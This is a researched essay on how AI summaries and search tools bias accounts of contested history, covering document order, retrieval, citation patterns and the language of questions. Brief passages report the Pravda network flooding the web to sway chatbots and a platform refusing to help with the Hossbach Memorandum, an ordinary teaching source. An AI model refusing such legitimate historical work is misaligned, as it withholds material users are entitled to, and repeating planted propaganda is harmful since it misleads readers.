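The choice of measures probably explains more of the apparent conflict between Huang and colleagues' result and Ma's. Suppose a summary is 60 per cent right-leaning, 30 per cent left-leaning and 10 per cent centrist when a right-leaning article comes first, and that moving a left-leaning article to the front swaps the first two figures. Order decides which side dominates, but the gap between the most and least represented leanings is 50 points both times. The summary's measured distance from the sources doesn't change either if left and right have equal shares of the sources. Tone and the number of names covered don't measure which side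 a summary favours. Huang and colleagues therefore showed that order doesn't make a summary more or less balanced overall, while Ma asked which article gains, so both results could be true.

The two experiments differ in other ways as well.

| | Ma | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 3 articles with different stances on abortion | 3 to 9 articles on one news event |
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 open models |
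| Instructions | Neutral overview, fair to all sides | Comprehensive summary |
| Length of summary | 150 to 220 words | Roughly 250 to 400 words |

The model had to leave more out of Ma's shorter summaries, and Chhabra and colleagues found the strongest bias where the summaries were shortest. Ma also matched articles by length and stance, apparently without requiring them to cover the same event. The first article can influence the topic of a summary more when three articles cover different court cases than when they report the same speech and share most of their facts. The choice of model explains the least, since nothing else suggests that Gemini is unusually sensitive to order. Repeating Huang and colleagues' experiment with the left first and then last, and reporting the left's share of each summary, would do much to settle the question.

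Huang and colleagues did find that the summaries under-represented centrist content. When they supplied equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles in random order, a classifier judged only 4 to 22 per cent of the summaries' content to be centrist, instead of a third. Most models leaned to the right, with up to 66 per cent right-leaning content for the largest Gemma, while the smaller Qwen models leaned to the left. Some of the shortfall may come from the classifier, which could be worse at recognising centrist text, and nobody checked its labels against human readers' judgements. The labels also describe publishers, and a centrist publisher's plain report of events may contain little that a left-leaning publisher's report lacks. Still, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that 18 models under-represented minority views when they summarised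 public opinion. In a history of radio, the position most at risk of being under-represented would be one like Hannah's, that neither Popov nor Marconi invented it.

Medium-sized models generally had the best balance across the five measures, and bigger models were not consistently fairer. Asking for fairness helped only partly. Instructions that set out how to represent several viewpoints gave the steadiest improvement. But a summary can become more balanced by becoming vaguer, and in all three model families the prompts meant to reduce bias also led to summaries that named fewer of the people and organisations in the sources.

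### Documents that contradict each other

Order matters more when two documents contradict each other. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six small open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. The models were right 82.5 per cent of the time when the correct page came first and 71.4 per cent when it came second. Reversing the order changed between 11 and 25 per cent of a model's answers. With no pages, the models were right 82.4 per cent of the time, so the conflicting pages did not help even when the correct one came first, and they reduced accuracy when it came second.

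The models differed widely. Moving the incorrect page to the front lowered Phi-4's accuracy from 85 to 65 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the six, only from 84 to 82. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that order generally mattered less for models that reason at length before answering.

Studies disagree on whether models give more weight to earlier or later evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models were less likely to abandon a belief when the evidence confirming it came first. But *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that the later source had more influence when a user's claim and a document disagreed. On common-sense questions, models relied on the document 36 per cent of the time when it came just before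 the question and 22 per cent when the user's claim came there instead. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) also found that later evidence generally had more influence. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that the small model Gemma 4 favoured earlier evidence, but the strength of this effect varied at least fivefold with the wording and was weaker than the effect of describing a source as official or up to date.

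The direction of position bias depends on the model and the layout of the input, so an editor can't correct for it by always putting the weaker source first. The newest systems may have this bias too. On 9.4 per cent of queries, shuffling the search results changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer about why the sources conflicted, according to *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

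No published experiment seems to have varied the order of historical documents. A researcher could easily test this by giving a current model Hannah's article and then Borisova's, reversing the order, and repeating both versions enough times to average out chance, to see whether the model changes whom it credits for radio. For now, the case for position bias in contested history rests on studies of abortion news, tweets and health advice.

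### Shuffling, averaging and reading one source at a time

In Olabisi and Agrawal's experiment, mixing the tweets cut the average gap between groups from 0.09–0.14 to 0.04. It worked because each input had 90 very short texts, so every stretch included tweets from all three groups. With two long books, shuffling only randomizes which goes first. That keeps the account from favoring the same side every time, which helps a company that answers thousands of questions, but the reader of any one answer still gets a biased account.

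Averaging over several orders deals with this better. Trying every order soon becomes impossible, since three documents have six orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. Rotation is cheaper: the document at the front moves to the back before each new run, so that n documents need only n runs and each stands once in every place. Suppose a document's influence is the sum of a weight w that it would have anywhere and a bonus b that depends only on its place. Its average over all the rotations is:

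average influence = w + (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

The second part is the same for every document, so position no longer favours any of them. The effect of position cancels exactly only if each position helps every document equally. This wasn't quite true in Ma's experiment, where first place helped articles supporting abortion rights somewhat more than those opposing them. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of models that process sound, notes that this kind of averaging has consistently reduced position bias in multiple-choice tests but requires more computing.

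A program can average the answers to a multiple-choice test, but a person or a model has to merge ten draft histories of radio into one text, and a model will again read them in some order. The drafts should at least differ less from one another than the original sources did. None of these studies measured how much bias remains after merging.

Another approach is to have the model summarise each source separately, to the same length and under the same headings, before it compares them. Hannah's account then can't affect how the model summarises Borisova's. The model still reads the summaries in some order when it compares them, but they are short and similar in form. The effect of this approach on position bias is also unmeasured. The nearest evidence is *AI Historian* (2026), which used separate stages to date events in the *Shiji*, a history of ancient China whose accounts of one person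 are often scattered over several chapters. One stage found clues to dates, another worked out the order of the narrative, and another checked passages against each other. On six cases, this was more accurate than either asking a model for everything at once or having people work alone.

The easiest remedy for an ordinary user is to let the model reason before it answers. In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, adding "Let's think step by step" cut the gap between the best and worst positions from 8.1 points to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left GPT-5.2's at 3.6. With 20 documents, DeepSeek's thinking mode was also steadier than its ordinary mode. In 38 per cent of the 65 questions Li and colleagues examined where thinking had helped, the ordinary mode had failed to compare conflicting information. Reasoning first may therefore make the account better as well as steadier.

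These methods remove only the bias that comes from a document's position. Claude 3 Opus represented the White-aligned tweets best in every order, so averaging over the orders would have left the gap in representation unchanged.

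## Which sources reach the model when it searches?

In the experiments on document order, researchers chose the documents and usually balanced the sides. When someone asks a chatbot who invented radio, a search system selects the documents instead. If it finds Hannah's article but not Borisova's, changing the order of the documents won't add Borisova's case to the answer.

### From question to citation

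The model may answer without searching. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and 8.8 per cent of the answers cited no sources. Those answers probably came from the models' weights.

If the model does search, the wording of the queries it writes favours some periods over others. *HistoRAG* (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026) measured this on 102,189 articles that the German magazine Der Spiegel published between 1950 and 1979. One search for coverage of computers used words typical of the 1970s, such as "EDV", a German abbreviation for electronic data processing. Of the 50 closest passages, 72 per cent came from the 1970s and none from the 1950s, when journalists wrote about an "Elektronenhirn", or electronic brain. Combining the vocabulary of all three decades did not fully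 solve the problem, because the years 1950 to 1954 still supplied only 4.2 per cent of the passages, although they made up 10.9 per cent of the collection. A search for the "invention of radio" could similarly miss early reports, whose writers called it wireless telegraphy.

Even trivial changes in a query's wording can affect which sources appear. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, studied Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its ordinary search results. They edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, for example by turning "what is" into "what's". They then compared the overviews' sources on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list. Two overviews for an identical query scored 0.69, while overviews from before and after an edit scored 0.49.

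The query then runs against an index, a collection of pages the search company could gather and use. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including the BBC, Reuters and the academic publishers Wiley and ScienceDirect. All of them block Google from using their pages in Gemini's answers. AI Overviews can still use these pages, but they cite sites with this block less often than ordinary search lists them. A history of radio could therefore leave out a good journal article because of a dispute over copyright and payment.

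Next comes ranking. Many systems use an embedding model, which turns the query and each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common measure of the match between a query vector q and a passage vector d is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. A passage scores high if it resembles the query, whether or not it is good evidence. When Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann had a language model grade passages for relevance to a historical question, the grades correlated with similarity at only 0.275. Ranking by similarity also favours whatever people wrote about most, because many near-identical passages can fill the top of the list. Twenty years of Soviet articles repeating the approved story of Popov could easily push a single dissenting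 article out of the top ten.

Finally, the system gives the model some of the highest-ranked pages, and the model cites some of what it has read, so the citations are an incomplete record of the search. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a paper on how brands appear in AI search, makes this point by citing Strauss and colleagues (2025), who distinguished the pages a model apparently visited from those it cited.

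### What AI search tools cite

Different tools find very different sources. Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 and compared the sources using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. Two lists of n sources each with a Jaccard similarity of J share 2nJ / (1 + J) sources. The last column of this table applies that formula to lists of nine, about the average length.

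| Lists compared | Jaccard similarity | Shared sources out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overview and ordinary Google results | 0.18 | about 3 |
| Gemini and ordinary Google results | 0.16 | 2 or 3 |
| AI Overview and Gemini | 0.11 | about 2 |
| Gemini, same query twice | 0.46 | about 6 |
| AI Overview, same query twice | 0.66 | about 7 |
| Ordinary Google results, same query twice | 0.78 | about 8 |

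When an edited query brought up different sources, the text of the summary tended to change too, with a correlation of 0.62 for AI Overviews. But search tools disagreed before AI, and Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's than with the sources from either of Google's AI tools.

Reliance on Wikipedia is also older than AI search. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 11,000 real queries, including 1,000 about history. Wikipedia was on the first page of ordinary Google results for 93 per cent of the history queries. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, cited it for 49 per cent of all queries when it could search. But the model typically cited only three sources, while a page of Google results has nine or ten, so a single Wikipedia article makes up more of what the reader sees. Google also showed an AI Overview for 81 per cent of the history queries,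 so many people now get a synthesis when they only wanted links.

Beyond Wikipedia, the citations are widely scattered. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, the 25 most cited websites received 24 per cent of all citations, while 59 per cent of websites appeared only once. *From Prompt to Recommendation* also summarises Yang's (2025) audit of more than 366,000 citations, which showed a similar pattern. OpenAI, Perplexity and Google favoured different sources, but each concentrated its citations on a limited set.

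Researchers disagree about whether AI tools choose worse sources than ordinary search. For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 15.0 per cent of Gemini's rated sources had questionable credibility, compared with 11.4 per cent for AI Overviews and 10.6 per cent for ordinary results. Only about half the sources had ratings. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), by contrast, found that the websites cited in overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results. The two studies used different queries, and the differences in the first are small, so neither shows which tool would find better sources on a border dispute.

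The language of the sources is more lopsided. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that about 75 per cent of the source websites cited by ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Grok had English titles. For the Chinese tools Qwen and Wenxin, 96 and 94 per cent had Chinese titles. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) also found that American and English-language sites dominated the citations of ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity. These findings make it less likely that a model will read everyone's sources, since even one that reads Russian well may receive hardly any Russian pages.

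### Disputed territories in 49 languages

The audits count websites, so they can't show whether the search results represented each side of a dispute. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) comes closer with BordIRLines, a dataset of 720 questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories. For each question, a search system picked the ten Wikipedia paragraphs it ranked most relevant, and a model then chose the territory's owner from a list of claimants.

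The search systems were more likely to return paragraphs in the language of the question than in other languages, by a factor of 1.29 for OpenAI's system and 1.64 for an open system called M3. Even when OpenAI's system could choose from every language relevant to the dispute, 94 per cent of the paragraphs it returned for English questions were in English.

Even so, retrieval made the answers less partisan. Li and colleagues scored geopolitical bias, the tendency to assign a territory to different countries depending on the language of the question. Command-R's score fell from 28.7 without documents to 12.2 with paragraphs in the question's language and 5.9 with paragraphs in all the relevant languages. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 23.6 to 0.9 with paragraphs in all the relevant languages. When Li and colleagues supplied paragraphs in a language other than the question's, the bias reversed,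 so the documents strongly influenced the answers.

A model can give the same answer in every language and still be wrong. Asked about Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, GPT-4o-mini favoured Russia when it had no documents and Ukraine when it did, because most of the documents supported Ukraine. Much of the international community rejects the annexation, so this was probably an improvement. But a model that follows its documents would do so just as readily if most of them were bad. Balanced documents also don't guarantee a balanced reading. On the Spratly Islands, GPT-4o used the same neutral English paragraph to support Vietnam when the question was in Vietnamese and China when it was in Chinese.

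The test has other limits. The models are now old. They also had to name one owner, although the fairest answer to many of these questions is to explain the dispute. All the paragraphs came from Wikipedia, and a search of the open web could well return more partisan material.

### Machine-written pages and planted stories

Some of the pages that models find were written by other models. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran 19,154 cited pages through an AI-writing detector, which flagged about 16 per cent. The share ranged from 7 per cent of ChatGPT's sources to 28 per cent of Copilot's. The true figures may be higher, because the detector missed about three in ten articles from news sites that journalists and experts had identified as machine-written. A machine-written page about Popov can be accurate, but like any copy, it is unlikely to add evidence.

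Search systems can make this worse. Several experiments have found that neural search systems rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with much the same meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes this to training, which teaches the systems to treat superficial features of a text as signs of relevance. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that the preference depends on the training data. Training on one popular dataset always produced it, while training on another produced a preference for human writing. Older systems that match keywords have no uniform preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

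People also write web pages to influence chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's arguments a third of the time.

A newer test was more encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

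The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR then compared how often each kind of tool failed to challenge a story at all. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. Even so, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links, but they varied a lot. Google's debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed on most.

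The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely the same rate as the search engines, so the chatbots' advantage didn't come from avoiding propaganda. Some of it probably came from questioning sources. For example, ChatGPT's answer about a petition against Taiwan's president included a warning that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. Bad sources may still have made some answers worse, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed, but that could also be because some stories had few good sources.

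Results also depend on which sources are available in the user's language. In a NewsGuard audit, 11 AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*). NewsGuard attributed the gap to the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language.

These findings are hard to extend to contested history. NPR's questions had clear answers, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. That is common for a little-known massacre or border war, where one side may have written nearly everything about it online.

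### A diary and a children's book

Some sources are not online. Jordan Sand's *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026) describes the wartime diary of a Japanese schoolgirl, Setsuko S., which her family printed privately in 2019. In August 1944 she wrote about Saipan, a Pacific island that American forces had captured the month before. She was in the Japanese countryside and had never been to Saipan, but she had read in a newspaper that Japanese civilians there had killed themselves. She hoped to be as strong as the women who died.

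Sand, a historian at Georgetown University, asked three chatbots what the diary said about Saipan. Gemini made the diarist a typist on the island and gave her diary an opening line from a soldier's diary that is widely quoted online. It also described her losing faith in the war, but the real entry is fervently patriotic. ChatGPT invented quotations. DeepSeek correctly answered that it knew of no public record of the diary.

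This was one question about one diary, and Sand does not generalise from DeepSeek's success. But the chatbots' inventions consistently replaced an unusual witness with a typical one, because most English texts that connect Japan with Saipan are about the battle. In a dispute over how Japanese civilians saw the war, that would remove the evidence that complicates the usual story. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a September 2023 audit of three chatbots' answers about wartime atrocities in Ukraine. The answers were usually accurate about Babyn Yar, the best-known massacre, but less accurate about lesser-known killings, such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv.

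A model can also present propaganda as a scholarly source. In *The Presence of Absence*, Lorna Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT when *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book published in Nazi Germany in 1938, came out. ChatGPT gave the wrong author, but it also pointed Waddington to a real mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary. In a later session, its answer was that no such mention existed. In a third, it gave a link labelled as a scholarly resource. The link led to a neo-Nazi edition of the book on the Internet Archive, with a preface honouring its publisher as a martyr, and the answer included no warning about this.

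Waddington, who teaches at the University of Leeds, recognised the edition on opening the file, but a student might not have. The historians who trusted a splinter group's website because it had footnotes made a similar mistake, so this failure isn't unique to machines. But a chatbot adds to the danger by presenting the source as reliable before the reader has seen it.

Safety rules can block a source even when the system has a link to it. Waddington gave one platform a link to the Hossbach Memorandum, a record of a 1937 meeting at which Hitler discussed plans for war. Lecturers have used the memorandum with undergraduates for decades, but the platform replied that it was unable to help.

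### Agents that keep searching

Many of these failures come from searching once and using whatever turns up. Research agents can avoid some of them because they increasingly update their plans after reading what they find, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). An agent that learns from its first results that early writers said "wireless telegraphy" can search again with that term, or in Russian. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that chatbots had found him a rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, and that the rebuttal existed only in Turkish.

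In *Generative AI and History in 2025*, Cameron Blevins describes testing this kind of search in a field he knows well, the history of the American state in the American West. In September 2025 he asked ChatGPT's Deep Research feature for an essay on the current scholarship. It searched for six minutes and wrote 7,000 words. Blevins found no glaring mistakes or invented citations, and the essay covered many of the main debates and historians he expected. He would have stressed some different work, but he judged the essay better in some ways than any he wrote as a doctoral student.

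The essay's weakness was its indirect sourcing. To summarise an article by the historian William Novak, it cited a blog post that excerpted another blog post, which summarised a published discussion of the article. Blevins explains that the model couldn't easily access paywalled articles or whole books. The summary was still accurate, but each retelling can shift the emphasis, and a historian whose work nobody has blogged about may be left out altogether. Blevins's subject also favoured the model, because it is widely discussed online in English.

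Blevins expected the paywall problem to ease as agents became able to log in to databases with a user's own account. Some agents are still designed not to do this. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes one that scores the quality of its sources and records where they disagree, but doesn't go behind paywalls or logins. Its developers also warn that it can't fully prevent bias from early search results. For example, an agent that begins with five American articles about Marconi may spend the rest of its search looking for more details about him.

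### How historians find their sources

Historians also use what they can reach. In a 2013 study, the historian Ian Milligan found that doctoral dissertations on Canadian history cited the Toronto Star roughly ten times as often in 2010 as in 1998, although the number of dissertations had hardly changed. The paper had become searchable online in between. Its importance to Canadian history had not grown to match, so convenience was shaping which newspapers historians used to represent the country. Handwritten sources have been harder to reach online because, as Blevins notes, they were difficult and expensive to transcribe, so many digital collections lean towards print. He expects newer models to help, since they can now read much difficult handwriting.

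Keyword search, which historians used long before chatbots, also misses some sources. Readers' letters make up 11 per cent of the Der Spiegel collection but only 3.9 per cent of the articles that Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann found with a list of computing terms. They think this is probably because readers used everyday words for the machines. A historian relying on that search would have read far more from journalists than from the public.

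A historian of radio who doesn't know Russian has to rely on translations, but knows which languages are missing, and readers can usually see the gap in the bibliography. Historians can also visit an archive, write to a family that owns a diary or ask a colleague what they have overlooked. Sand could teach with Setsuko's diary because he had a printed copy and translated it himself.

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann borrow a remedy from historians, who sample evenly across a period. Their system divides the thirty years into windows, such as five-year intervals, and retrieves the same number of passages from each. The historian then chooses which sources to keep before any model interprets them. The same method could reserve places for each language or each side of a dispute. Quotas would have helped Borisova against a mass of English articles about Marconi. But a quota for every side, like equal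 space, would have let in David Irving.

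## Does the language of the question change the history given?

Even with web search turned off, a model may answer a historical question differently depending on the language of the question. Its weights come from text in many languages, and people write about Popov differently in Russian and in English. Two users who ask the same model who invented radio, one in each language, may therefore get different answers, and neither could tell from their answer that the language had affected it.

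### How a language carries a national account

Wikipedia's language editions often disagree about wars despite their shared neutrality rule. In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) studied articles on 2,542 battles from 158 wars since 1900 in 20 editions. They translated the articles into English and used a program to score how much power and agency the verbs gave each side. A side that "defeated" its enemy, for example, scores higher than one that "survived." Editions differed systematically in how they described the two sides of wars their own language communities had fought in, but they described other wars in much the same way.

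Some Wikipedia editions portrayed their own side as more powerful than the enemy and others as less powerful, which might suit a nation that remembers itself as a victim. The editions were more consistent about blame. Xia and Gomez-Zara cite a 2020 study of 35 conflicts by Oeberst and colleagues, in which each edition portrayed its own group as less immoral and less responsible than its opponent. They also cite research on Croatian Wikipedia, where a few powerful administrators allowed nationalist revisionism to persist. The Serbian edition had no comparable distortion, although its language is very similar, and power there was more widely shared, so the slant depends on who controls the writing in a language.

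A model trained on all of this text learns each language's account along with the language. When a question is in Russian, the most probable next tokens are also Russian, and in Russian text the words "inventor of radio" often appear near Popov's name, whereas in English text they appear more often near Marconi's.

What a model learns in one language can still affect its answers in another. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models scored the power of state and society in different countries' histories. Translating the prompts for five countries changed the scores only a little. The models often wrote out their reasoning in English whatever the language of the prompt, so they may still have relied on the same English sources. The study therefore treats the small changes as a lower bound on the effect of language.

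### Who invented what, in twelve languages

Guey and colleagues tested whether the language of a question changes the answer, using 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. In June 2026 they put questions in twelve languages to eleven models, five from American developers, five from Chinese developers and one from Europe. They used an open form of question ("Who invented X?") and a form that gave two claimants to choose between, with the order of the names balanced. Each model answered every question five times, which gave 75,896 usable answers.

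Judge models then classed 60.5 per cent of the answers as presenting the credit as contested. Another 34.9 per cent put one claimant first but named a rival or mentioned that some people disagree. The remaining 4.6 per cent showed erasure, meaning they presented one side's claim as settled and named no rival.

The language of the question affected which claimants the answers named.

| Claimant | Invention | Claimant's language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
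|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Reis | Telephone | German | 65% | 51% |
| Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Marconi | Radio | Italian | 100% | 98% |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99% | 98% |
| Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% |

Across all 49 main claimants, asking in a claimant's language raised the odds of naming that claimant by 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 33 to 143 per cent. This allows for the length of the answer, the form of the question, and how prominent and how heavily commemorated each claimant is. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

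odds = p / (1 − p)

Raising the odds by 80 per cent would raise a claimant's share of answers from 50 to 64 per cent, or from 90 to 94 per cent. The average effect was 6.3 percentage points. Popov is an extreme case, because his odds rose about sixfold and no other claimant gained more than 19 points.

Nearly every answer about radio named Marconi, whatever the language. Russian answers usually named Popov too, while about half the answers in other languages left him out. Since Popov has a serious claim to inventing radio, Russian-speaking users got the fuller history. The same thing happened to a lesser degree with the telephone and the airplane. Models named Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers in nearly every answer in any language, and named their less famous rivals more often in the rivals' own languages.

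The erasure rate was 11.2 per cent on open questions and 3.1 per cent on questions that named two claimants. The overall rate of 4.6 per cent is lower than most users would see, because only 252 of the 1,380 questions were open and someone who has never heard of Popov can't name him in a question. The rate for radio was just 0.8 per cent, but by the study's design only one in fifteen answers about radio came from an open question. Language also had a larger effect on open questions, where asking in a claimant's language tripled the odds that the answer named that claimant.

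Models most often omitted rival claimants for insulin (23.6 per cent), the liquid-fuel rocket (16.2) and the airplane (10.0). In each case, English-speaking claimants dominate the literature: Frederick Banting, Robert Goddard and the Wright brothers. No answer about calculus named only Newton or only Leibniz as its undisputed inventor. These rates don't directly measure source bias, because Guey and colleagues required a published source for each dispute but did not judge how strong the rival claims were. If the evidence for one inventor is overwhelming, a short answer that names only that inventor may be fair.

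The share of answers that erased rivals also varied by model, from 0.7 per cent for the Chinese model GLM-5.1 to 11.5 per cent for Grok 4.3. Answer length can't explain much of this difference, although Guey and colleagues suggest that models that write short answers have less room for rivals. GPT-5.3 erased rivals in only 3.2 per cent of its answers, though they averaged 207 tokens and Grok's averaged 641.

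### How far the invention study can be trusted

The study included magnetic resonance imaging as a control. Its three main claimants are all associated with English, so there was no contest between languages for the models to reproduce. Guey and colleagues report little or no language effect here, but models still named two of the three claimants about 4 points more often in English than in other languages, and the third 2 points more often. A gain as small as Meucci's 6 points may therefore have little to do with national memory, though Popov's 37 points are much too large to dismiss this way.

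It is also unclear what in the training text produces the effect. Guey and colleagues checked for eight signs that a nation commemorates a claimant, such as a holiday, banknote or statue. The language effect grew with the number of signs, and Popov had all eight. But Choe Yun-ui, a Korean claimant to movable type, had none and still gained 11 points in Korean, while the Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele had five and gained nothing in Swedish. Adjusting for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language barely changed the result.

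The two judge models agreed on 98.4 per cent of decisions about whether an answer named a claimant, but no human coders checked them. Answers were in the language of the question 99.2 per cent of the time, so the study can't show whether Popov becomes more prominent because the question is in Russian or because the answer is. Asking in Russian for an answer in English would help to separate these effects. An answer can also name Popov only to dismiss him, so naming a claimant doesn't necessarily mean giving him credit.

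Nine of the twelve languages are European, and only one dispute has a Chinese claimant. Disputes like the one over the telephone are also fairly harmless, so the results may not carry over to disputes over a border or a massacre.

### Transylvania and the Nordic countries

*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* tested 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English on 14 statements about sensitive historical topics. One was that Transylvania, which Romania and Hungary have long disputed, had a mostly Romanian population in 1918. Another was that a population with its own language and culture continued to live in Dacia, the Roman province in what is now Romania, after the emperor Aurelian withdrew from it.

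Answers in different languages nearly always agreed that Romania's wartime regime was responsible for crimes committed during the Holocaust, but they diverged on questions closer to national identity. Hungarian answers about Transylvania's population matched the consensus of all models and languages only 38% of the time, as one would expect if Hungarian text gives a Hungarian account. Russian answers had the lowest rate of agreement on Dacia, at 31%, which is harder to predict from rivalry between Romania and Hungary alone.

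Some of the variation was unrelated to language. A model asked the same yes-or-no question four times in one language gave four identical answers in only 75 to 81 per cent of cases. Someone who asks once in Romanian and once in Hungarian could easily mistake chance for national bias. Models also sometimes agreed with a statement and then gave it a low score on a scale from 1 to 10. The yes-or-no instructions did not allow "It depends", although a historian might well give that answer when asked whether the 1920 Treaty of Trianon was an injustice to Hungarians. The forced answers show which way a model leans when it has to choose, but not how it would write about Transylvania if it could explain the dispute.

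Language mattered less in a Nordic study. Pelevina and Mervaala (2026), in *Whose story wins?*, questioned ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral in Finnish, Swedish and English about colonialism, the NATO alliance and the climate. They found notable differences between models and between wordings, but only occasional ones between languages. For example, the answers mostly listed harms when the question was how NATO's presence undermined the security of Indigenous peoples, but ChatGPT and Mistral listed benefits when asked how it improved that security. The study is a close reading of a small set of answers, so it can't measure the size of these effects.

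One difference between languages arose because ChatGPT and DeepSeek took the Finnish word for obstructing climate policy to mean obstructing climate change itself. Makhortykh and colleagues similarly found in their 2023 audit that Bing Chat often gave irrelevant answers in Ukrainian, especially to questions with less common historical terms. A model's poor grasp of a language can therefore be mistaken for national bias.

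The Nordic result is compatible with the one on inventions, because Finnish, Swedish and English don't correspond to opposing sides in most of these disputes. The main contest over Nordic colonialism is between the states and Indigenous peoples such as the Sámi, who live in the far north of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. Pelevina and Mervaala found Sámi perspectives largely absent unless the question mentioned Indigenous peoples, and thin even in answers about colonialism. They asked no questions in a Sámi language. There is a large body of Russian text supporting Popov, but a people with little writing online may not have that advantage, even when its members ask in their own language.

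### The developer's country

The country where a company builds a model could also matter, whatever language the user writes in. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues tested this in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), using 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, they gave four models a neutral description and two opposing national viewpoints. The models had to choose one viewpoint, call both equally correct, or call both misleading.

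On events involving the United States and China, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American viewpoint 81 per cent of the time. GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank, chose it 71 per cent of the time, and also preferred the American viewpoint to the Soviet one in 64 per cent of cases. China's Qwen and Meta's Llama more often called the two viewpoints equally correct. The developer's country predicted poorly which viewpoint a model favoured. The US-China figures come from 14 events, each asked about three times, and all four models are now old.

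Choosing the American viewpoint is not necessarily source bias, since the evidence may have favoured it for some of those events. The effect of labels is better evidence of bias. When Salnikov and colleagues labelled each viewpoint with the correct country, leaving the arguments unchanged, GigaChat went from choosing the American one 71 per cent of the time to 14 per cent, and mostly switched to "equally correct". Asking the models to be unbiased had little effect, but asking them to answer as a "Chinese patriot" made every model choose the Chinese viewpoint at least 93 per cent of the time.

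Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, ran a much larger test in late 2024. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably.

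That comparison changes both the language and the developer. The study's averages by region don't fully separate the two either, because most of the Chinese models and all the Russian ones answered only in their home language and English. Buyl and colleagues note that language and region are closely tied, and they don't claim to have found the causes. Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini described figures associated with progressive causes more favourably than the others did, and Grok described defenders of national sovereignty more favourably.

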